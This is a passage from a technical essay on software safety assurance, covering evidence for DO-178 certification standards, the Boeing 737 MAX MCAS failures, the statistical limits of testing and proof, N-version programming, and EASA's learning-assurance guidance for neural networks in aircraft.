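It is also plausible that the standard would help, partly because it controls changes to the software. In an FDA study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, faulty software caused 242, and in 192 of these the developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. Recording each version and tracing each change to the tests it affects guards against such defects.

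Independent review is another factor. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, praised the shuttle's software checks. A separate group tested the software as if it were a sceptical customer, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. This cost an estimated $1,000 per line of code.

Standards can also change how people behave. An engineer at a large computer company told the committee that compulsory spending on safety had made managers more willing to consider better practices in general. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on how to assess software safety standards, Graydon and Holloway add that a standard lets certifiers refuse approval until the developers adopt a safer design, even one the standard does not describe.

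Common expectations took longer to establish. DO-178B was deliberately imprecise so that it would be widely acceptable, and different evaluators reached very different results. One might be satisfied with a completed checklist where another found numerous deficiencies, and DO-178B provided no basis for deciding which was right. In a survey cited by the National Research Council's committee, 76 per cent of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Further guidance and special training for certifiers later made assessments more uniform. This history bears on the Aston premise that common records allow common checks, because the records alone did not make the checks consistent.

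### Why the safety record does not settle the matter

The committee concluded that the good record "is not in itself evidence" that the processes in DO-178B are necessary or cost-effective. Graydon and Holloway give several reasons for the same caution. Careful developers may be the common cause of both good compliance and good software. Serious failures are so rare that many applications have not run long enough to show how often they occur. Developers have used several editions of the standard, and some assessors have been more lenient than others. Even if the standard suited past aircraft, it may suit more complex or autonomous ones less well.

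In a factory, engineers can infer a product's quality from the process that made it, because the items on a production line are identical and testing a sample provides evidence about the rest. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so one program provides little evidence about the next. Even an organisation with an excellent process can produce seriously flawed software. The National Research Council committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to be evidence of dependability.

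It is hard to judge whether a standard process makes software dependable by comparing fault counts. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that the most critical software should show no faults after development and no failures in operation, which leaves little to count. They proposed testing a theory that uses confidence that the software is free of faults to derive a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failure.

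Computer security allows a more direct comparison, because attackers and researchers find many more faults there. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, with seven levels of assurance. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at level 4, which cost many millions of dollars. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, the company also analysed likely attacks and used tools to search the code for errors during development. Windows Server 2003 had about half as high a rate of critical vulnerabilities as Windows 2000, even before it passed an evaluation against the same requirements.

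The figures are Microsoft's, and a member of the National Research Council's committee had taken part in that work. The two systems must also have differed in other respects. Still, the explanation is credible, because the evaluators mainly examined documents and security features, whereas the improvement came from fewer coding errors. The case is a reason not to treat passes in different projects as comparable evidence. However, the change in development practice probably did improve the product.

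### German's findings and the dispute about them

Comparisons between airborne software of different levels would often be the most useful evidence, and one exists. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), German, who advised the British Ministry of Defence on certifying military aircraft, reported on software for flight control, engines, brakes and other systems. Analysts had examined the code without running it, a method called static analysis. German found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

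The National Research Council's committee inferred from an earlier version of this work that MC/DC did not significantly help to find serious remaining defects, since the main difference between the two levels is that Level A requires it. The committee also cited survey results in which 59 per cent of respondents thought MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent thought it never did. The survey result is ambiguous, since a test may find few errors because it is weak or because earlier work has removed them.

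German's 2003 article lists anomaly rates for each programming language, but not the rates for each level that are behind the comparison. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines of code. Code in SPARK, a restricted language designed to make programs easier to analyse, averaged four. About 1 per cent of all the anomalies had implications for safety.

In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Daniels (2019) disputed the conclusion about DO-178B. Daniels had led one of the teams that analysed the code in about 1996 for Lloyd's Register, Aston's partner in the neural network project. According to Daniels, most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts examined it, and they recorded every type of anomaly, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

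Daniels had analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. A supplier with no experience of safety-critical software had hired a single contractor to write it. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The engineer responsible for approving the software rejected it, and another supplier provided a replacement.

This is one participant's recollection after more than twenty years, and Daniels allowed that some of the software might have completed verification. But if most of it had not, the comparison cannot show whether MC/DC works, and German's claim that extensive testing leaves such anomalies in place also loses support. The rejected program is even weak evidence for certification. However, setting aside German's findings provides no evidence that the additional testing at Level A makes software safer.

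More recent work shows that certified software can still contain significant defects. In *Experience with static analysis*, a talk about examining already certified safety systems, Stroud (2026) described the input and output modules of a widely used industrial control system. A tool flagged 2,462 possible defects. Analysts reviewed these and found eight significant ones, or 0.07 per thousand lines of code. This is very low compared with the one fault per thousand lines that experts quoted by Stroud regarded as world class, but it covers only the types of defect that the tool could detect.

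One of the eight concerned a clock that counted milliseconds. The processor read the clock's value in two halves, and if the clock moved on at the wrong instant between the two reads, the recorded time was wrong by about 66 seconds. This would happen about once every 20.8 years on one device, but about every four months across 60 devices. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find such a fault. The example suggests that certified software can be of high quality and still benefit from a technique that its certification did not depend on. It does not show how much of the quality came from the standard, because there was no uncertified system for comparison.

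### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that conformed perfectly to its requirements could still be dangerous, because the requirements themselves could be wrong. The National Research Council's committee cited a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3 per cent of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. The committee considered errors in working out and recording the requirements to be by far the largest class of problem.

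The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case. This flight-control function adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. It relied on one sensor to measure this angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

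The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail. These were features of the design, so code that implemented them faithfully would have been correct.

Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar view of the Lion Air crash in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). They wrote in their list of contributing factors, reproduced by World of Aviation, that reliance on a single sensor "was deemed appropriate and met all certification requirements". That judgement was based on incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit. The investigators also criticised Boeing for classifying unintended MCAS activation as "major" instead of "hazardous", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report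 finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

American investigators at the NTSB examined the same assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had followed FAA guidance on how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a fault, but the NTSB pointed out that the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once.

Supporters of DO-178C can fairly reply that none of this is the standard's responsibility. As Graydon and Holloway explain, DO-178C takes the safety requirements from an earlier analysis of the whole aircraft, which has its own standard, and aims to show that the software meets them. Stricter testing of MCAS would have checked more thoroughly that it responded to its one sensor as designed. However, the earlier analysis also used standard methods. The Indonesian investigators described the mistaken assumptions about pilots as consistent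 with industry guidelines. In this case, a shared method spread the mistake, and compliance made it harder to notice.

### Arguments in place of compliance

One response is to state explicitly why compliance with a standard should give any confidence. Graydon and Holloway suggest extracting the standard's implicit argument and looking for gaps. Graydon and Kelly propose a method for doing this in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*. Holloway applied the idea to DO-178C by reconstructing its unstated assurance case.

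In outline, the argument makes four claims. The software's high-level requirements satisfy the system requirements, the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones, the code implements the low-level requirements, and the tests confirm the result on the actual computer. If all four hold, the software meets the system requirements. The argument assumes that those requirements are safe. This outline helps to locate the MCAS failure, but it does not measure how strongly each activity supports its claim.

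The Overarching Properties go further. Specialists from regulators, NASA and industry developed this proposal as an alternative to satisfying a long list of objectives. A developer would instead have to show three things:

- Intent: the defined behaviour of the system is correct and complete with respect to what people need from it.
- Correctness: the system implements that defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
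- Innocuity: any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent corresponds closely to validation, and correctness to verification. A developer of MCAS would have had to defend using only one sensor under intent, whatever the test results. But the proposal does not specify how much evidence is enough, so an assessor could have accepted the same mistaken assumptions about pilots.

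The National Research Council's committee recommended a "dependability case", a form of safety case with explicit, preferably numerical claims and stated assumptions about the software's environment. The developer may choose any process, but records of it still matter, for instance to prove that the tested software is the software in use.

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted safety arguments for aircraft in 1992. German reported that when engineers preparing such an argument worked upwards from individual components, they typically listed 700 to 1,500 hazards in no order of importance. If they instead started from about ten types of possible accident, they could identify the roughly 100 hazards that mattered most.

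Arguments of this kind depend heavily on who writes and judges them. The developer has an interest in finding the argument convincing, and the assessor has to notice what it leaves out. The National Research Council's committee admitted that the necessary skills were probably scarce, and advised that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to construct. Critics often add that goal-based standards need more competent regulators than prescriptive ones do. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) treated this as an open question and sketched experiments to answer it. So the alternatives to compliance also lack evidence that they produce safer systems.

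### What conventional practice has standardised

Conventional practice has gone furthest in standardising activities, one of the four things that a verification standard could specify. Two teams that follow DO-178C at the same level will both review their requirements, trace them to code and test against them. They may still choose different techniques, so Graydon and Holloway suggest studying the particular combinations of techniques that developers use as well as the standards themselves.

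Software measures are only partly standardised. Structural coverage has an exact definition and means the same in a brake controller as in a fuel system, but it measures how thoroughly the software was tested, not how safe it is. It is also poorly suited to neural networks, because a single prediction may execute every line of code whatever the weights are. The failure rates in IEC 61508 describe how the finished system behaves, but engineers can seldom measure them for software at the higher safety integrity levels.

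An assessor can check whether testing achieved complete coverage, which is a common pass mark, but usually has to infer from the developers' choice of techniques whether the software meets the limit for a safety integrity level (SIL).

Conventional practice has not standardised how much confidence a pass justifies. Graydon and Holloway found no agreement even on what it would mean for a standard to "work". A standard might reduce uncertainty about safety, prevent known mistakes, make developers more competent or strengthen the position of certifiers, and each of these effects would need a different test. The Aston premise that control brings dependability therefore remains plausible but unmeasured after four decades of airborne software standards. Nabney and colleagues qualified it with a bracketed "usually", which is still reasonable.

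## How much testing and proof can establish

A standard method can ensure that every team tests its software, but not that the tests cover every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 580,000 years. Engineers therefore test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This is riskier for software than for a mechanical part. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 8 and 10 correctly may still fail on 9. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, and rarely because a measurable stress has grown too large.

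### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the probability that a program fails on one randomly chosen use. If the tests are independent and represent real use, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass 100 tests in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so passing 100 tests is weak evidence that a program fails less often than that.

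To find an upper limit for p at 95 per cent confidence, an engineer looks for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure probability p were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tests would be free of failures. This does not make it 95 per cent probable that the program is good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the program was to be good enough before the tests. Nor is 3/n an estimate of p, which may be far lower or even zero.

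Showing that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs some 47,000 tests. Correcting the fault does not turn the earlier tests into a run without failures, because the corrected program is a new one and the correction may have introduced another fault.

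The same rule holds for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of tests. To show a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run without failing for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Showing that one unit meets even the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, one dangerous failure in a million hours, would also take about 340 years. Engineers can therefore seldom measure the failure rates that IEC 61508 sets for software. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

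### When 7,200 tests count as fewer

Suppose a sleep-scoring system had made no errors on 7,200 test samples, the size of the Questar test set. The rule would put its error probability at no more than 3/7,200, or about 4 in 10,000. But this bound holds only if the samples are independent, and readings taken one second apart are not. Errors therefore tend to come in bursts, and a short recording can easily miss them all.

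*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one extra quantity, r, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The model implies that, when failures are rare, n tests without a failure count as about n(1 − r) independent ones. If r is 0.9, a burst of errors lasts ten seconds on average, so the 7,200 samples count as 720 and the limit rises to about 0.4 per cent. If bursts last 30 seconds on average, the samples count as 240 and the limit is 1.25 per cent.

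The dependence can be even stronger if some errors come from features of a particular person's EEG, because more hours of recording from the same sleeper then add very little evidence. If the recordings came from ten people and the system worked on all of them, then at the same level of confidence it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of people.

In addition to independence, testing requires cases drawn with the frequencies that occur in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Someone must also know the right answer to each test, because if the testers miss some of the errors, the results will understate the error rate.

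### The argument that very low rates are beyond testing

Two papers from 1993 drew the general conclusion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

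Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Extrapolating from a program's improvement during testing does not avoid the need for very long tests. In this method, developers remove each fault they find, record how long the next one takes to appear, and fit a curve to the improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the later ones take longer to find and removing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli applied such a curve to six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take from 45,000 to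 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of belief. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of

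t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten.

It is reasonable to require a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a single critical system has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. However, nobody can show by testing that a system meets this requirement.

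The DO-178 standard sets no numerical target for the probability of remaining software errors, because its drafters looked for a way to estimate that probability and found none they trusted. British nuclear guidelines of the time kept numerical targets but did not allow anyone to claim a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the rest of the plant had to provide any further safety required. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, which is feasible for some systems.

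### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about the software before they test it. They may know that it has worked well elsewhere, that specialists have analysed its code, or that an experienced team developed it by a sound process. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the software is, and update it with the test results. The calculation then includes evidence about the development process, which the 3/n rule leaves out.

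This approach requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no development record can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few statements from the assessor. For example, she might be 75 per cent confident that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The method then gives the least favourable result among all the priors that agree with this statement.

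Let θ be her prior confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a demanding target ε, and let b be the limit that she has to establish. In the least favourable case, good software only just meets ε, and bad software fails only slightly more often than b allows, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After n tests without failure, her confidence that the software meets b is at least

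θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and b at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these numbers of tests:

| Prior confidence in the demanding target | Clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| 75 per cent | 20,500 |
| 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95 per cent confident needs no tests, because she has assumed the conclusion. That is justified only if her evidence supports the starting figure.

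Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its past applications. Without other knowledge, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent confidence in the next program. But each of those eight programs must be shown to have met the target of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 failure-free demands per program. Years of ordinary service may supply them at no extra cost. The new program must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. A certificate of compliance with a standard does not by itself establish either the past successes or the similarity.

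Where the evidence exists, it can greatly reduce the testing needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars, for which road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than an average American driver, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The formula requires only 69 million if the assessor begins 90 per cent confident that the car is about a hundred times safer than that driver. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same figures, but also shows that the method can require more testing than the alternatives. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods.

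The savings are not enough for the strictest targets. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a flight controller fails no more than once in 10 billion hours. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in a billion hours, she would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years.

Seemingly harmless details of the prior also affect how much testing is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the conservative method with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. One of their requirements was a 99 per cent probability that the software would handle its next 46 demands. With the uniform prior, this requirement and two others chosen to match it each needed 4,602 demands without a failure. The conservative method needed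 between 39,294 and 51,882, although both approaches gave the same probabilities to three broad ranges of reliability and differed only in how they spread the probability within each range. Salako and Muhammad accept that at very high levels of reliability the assessor's prior statements will strongly influence the result.

Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor allows any chance that test results are not independent and failures cluster, a long run without failures can eventually lower her confidence. The tests may have been too easy, or the testers may have overlooked failures, and these explanations become more plausible as the run gets longer. If she also allows that the software may have no faults, her confidence does not fall in this way, but it can level off. For example, if she gives a 70 per cent probability to faultless software and 5 per cent to clustering, her guaranteed confidence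 approaches 93 per cent and never reaches 95, however many tests she runs.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers use N-version programming to try to achieve greater reliability than testing can establish for a single program. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If testing supports a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each of two programs, the probability that both fail is 1 in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000) only if they fail independently.

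Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

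Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 323 of the million tests and a program from Irvine failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

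Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the common faults they examined.

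Programs can fail together even without sharing a mistake because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying the two failure rates would predict a joint failure once in a million uses, but the real figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

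The experiment covered only one application, its longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions gives some gain in reliability over a single one. How large the gain will be in a particular system is still an open question.

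It is hard to establish by testing whether the programs in a system fail independently, as an example from Butler and Finelli shows. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

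The question has become practical again because language models now write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. The same caution applies to the committees of neural networks that Paven recommended, since networks trained on the same data may fail on the same cases.

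### What proof adds and what it leaves out

A proof can cover inputs that nobody will ever test. For example, suppose a program takes two numbers, a and b, and returns a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. In both cases, the output is at least as large as each input, so this property holds for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers. The proof requires no sampling and does not depend on how often each input occurs in use.

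However, a program that always returned the largest possible number would satisfy the same claim. The specification should also have required the result to be one of the two inputs. Proof is therefore a very strong form of verification but contributes almost nothing to validation. A proof about a neural network depends on its specification in the same way.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a wrong proof gives no indication of how often the program fails. Their more fundamental concern is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real computer, network or aircraft. In 1993 they thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems yet. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*,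 argue that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

Later work gives a better idea of what proof can achieve. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation stages preserve the meaning of a program. The tests found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But in the proved middle stages, even after about six years of processor time, they found no errors of the kind found in every other compiler.

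Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. Although the developers had proved the central protocols correct, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. All 16 were outside the protocols, in the specifications, the verification tools, and the code connecting the proved parts to the rest of the system, such as code that handled files and network messages.

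In both studies, the proofs were largely reliable within their scope, and testing found the errors outside it. A proof can also support a Bayesian argument by giving an assessor grounds for believing that part of a program has no faults. The assessor still has to judge how likely it is that the specification, the tools and the assumptions about the program's environment are correct.

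## What current standards require of learned systems

When Nabney and colleagues argued in 1997 that a common method would give assessors common records, nobody had published such a method for neural networks. Aviation now has a detailed one. EASA, the European aviation regulator, developed it in two projects between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software for civil aircraft. EASA calls it learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give confidence in a trained model and its data.

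### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the work at the same level on the left. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W, which *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes step by step. Developers go down from requirements through data to training, then up to check the trained model. They go down again to install the model on the aircraft's computer, then up to check the installed version. The second V is necessary because the installed model can differ from the trained one.

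EASA's 2024 guidance turns this process into numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Suppose an engine maker wants to put a network like the marine engine's into an aircraft, to warn the pilots of overheating ten minutes ahead.

The maker first writes a plan for the whole learning process, then records the requirements for the learned component. These cover its function, safety, security and interfaces, and include detecting inputs from outside the operating domain. Separate requirements cover properties of the data such as origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component review whether the operating parameters, their ranges and the links between them are correct and complete.

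The Aston project had noticed that developers often fail to revise the specification as they learn what the network can do, and EASA also addresses this weakness. Training and data preparation produce new requirements, such as needing a sensor reading every half-second. The maker has to document that it validated each new requirement and passed it to the people doing the safety assessment.

At this step, the maker may define a narrower domain for the network than for the system around it, limiting the design to conditions in which the network performs well enough. This is sensible if something else covers the remaining conditions, but it complicates later comparisons because two networks may have the same error rate over very different domains.

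**Data management.** The maker records where the data came from, how people labelled them, what it cleaned or transformed, and how it divided them into training, validation and test sets. Another engineer should be able to trace each set to its source and repeat every operation. The assessor can check the data for accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence, though the last three are harder to check than they look.

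**Training.** Before training, the maker records the type of network, the learning algorithm, the error function and its link to the performance measures, how it chooses starting weights, and the hardware and software. Paven asked for most of this in 1996. The maker also has to set acceptable levels for robustness, for bias (error that remains because the model is too simple) and for variance (how much the model changes with a different sample of training data). The main check is whether the maker justified these choices in its plans. If the maker relies on the training software instead of checking its output, it also has to show that the software can be relied on.

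In verification of learning, the developer measures its selected model's performance on the test set. It records the results and the cases in which the model failed, which go to the safety assessment. The assessor checks the results against the requirements and examines how far they will hold for new data.

In the implementation step, the maker converts the trained model for the aircraft's computer and records each conversion. For example, developers often train with 32-bit numbers and then round the weights to 8 bits to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding can move each one by up to 0.004. One such change hardly matters, but a network may have thousands of weights, and the combined effect may matter. The maker therefore checks whether the properties shown for the trained model still hold after conversion.

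To verify the deployed model, the maker tests the converted network on the target computer. Some tests are standard for any software, such as measuring how long a calculation takes and how much memory it uses. Others repeat the accuracy measurements. Finally, an independent review confirms that the data met their requirements and that the maker used them correctly throughout, and the whole system is checked against its own requirements using conventional methods.

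If every maker followed these steps, assessors would receive much the same types of record from each. These would include several that the Oxford team behind Questar, the sleep-scoring system in the Aston study, never wrote. This is good evidence for the Aston study's premise about common records. Whether the same records lead to the same checks depends mainly on the data and on generalisation.

### Are the data complete?

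EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the examples in each of the resulting boxes, as Paven did. The maker should choose the number of intervals to suit each parameter. Suppose the engine maker has 50,000 readings and five parameters. With five intervals per parameter, there are 3,125 boxes holding an average of 16 readings each, and the data may look complete. With ten intervals, there are 100,000 boxes, and at least half are empty. Because the number of empty boxes depends on the grid as well as the data, it means little unless the assessor knows why the maker chose that grid.

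EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for the hardest checks: data completeness and representativeness, generalisation, and robustness. EASA reports that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods, and that this usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. Fischer gave a similar warning in 1997.

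The project did identify useful tools. Principal component analysis reduces data with many variables to the two or three directions in which the data vary most, so an engineer can plot them and look for gaps and clusters. The plot cannot show gaps in the directions it leaves out. An entropy-based analysis measures how complex the examples are, and can identify regions so complex that the data probably do not represent them well enough. A similarity analysis compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets.

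Completeness is much harder to prove for images. A camera used to detect other aircraft may capture them against cloud, forest, sea or a city, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes such proof as a significant engineering hurdle, since EASA expects evidence that the operating domain has no safety gaps.

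Data are representative when they follow the same distribution as the conditions of use. For a single parameter such as altitude, the maker can check this with ordinary statistical tests. For images, EASA and Daedalean proposed a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the operating domain. The estimate should be high for data from inside the domain and low for data from outside it. Testing the program takes little effort because it requires no labelled examples, but somebody has to choose the outside data, and choosing data that are easy to distinguish from the domain will make the program look better than it is.

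Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. An aircraft engine runs mostly at cruising power, so a representative set of readings has few from rare conditions, such as a hot-day climb with a worn engine. A set that covers all conditions evenly has far more of these readings than occur in use, so its average error will not match the average error in flight. The maker may need separate test sets, one to estimate the overall error rate and another to find conditions where the network performs poorly, and an assessor has to know which set a reported figure came from.

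For safety-related applications, EASA specifies that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is only a minimum, because it still allows near-copies. EASA also expects the independence requirement to vary with the level of danger, and would consider allowing some overlap in low-criticality applications. Two makers could therefore both pass the independence check even if they separated their data quite differently.

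### How well will the network generalise?

EASA's objective is that the maker should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap G between the error rate measured during development and the error rate in use. One classical bound depends on the number of training examples N and on the VC dimension d, which measures how complicated a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible labelling. With probability at least 1 − δ,

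G < √[ ( d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / N ]

For a small network with d = 100 and 10,000 training examples, the gap G between the error rates on training data and new data could be as large as 0.23, at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). A network that errs on 2 per cent of its training data might then err on 25 per cent of new data. With d at one million, it would take more than 100 billion examples to lower this limit to one percentage point. EASA accepts that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

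It therefore also allows bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on how complicated the model is. A standard one is Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent test examples gives

G < √[ ln(2/δ) / 2n ]

With 10,000 test examples and the same confidence, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Here the gap, G, is the difference between the error in use and the error on the test set, which the maker must not have used in training. The bound depends on the same assumptions about the test examples as the 3/n rule, so it is only as reliable as the data management that produced them.

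Two makers' files can each have a "generalisation bound" heading, with 23 points under one and 1.4 under the other, even though the networks are equally good. An assessor can deal with this difference if each maker states its method and assumptions. A standard that required only the heading would not make the files comparable.

Even the tighter bound is an average over the domain, so a network may perform much worse in one part of it. EASA therefore adds objectives for stability and robustness, which concern how much the output changes when the input changes slightly or when conditions are adverse. The maker chooses the measures and acceptable levels, and the stability tests should use disturbances of a size that occurs in the operating domain. For the engine, this could mean shifting each sensor reading by its normal error and requiring the predicted temperature to change by less than 5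 °C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives.

### Aviation's rules are still drafts

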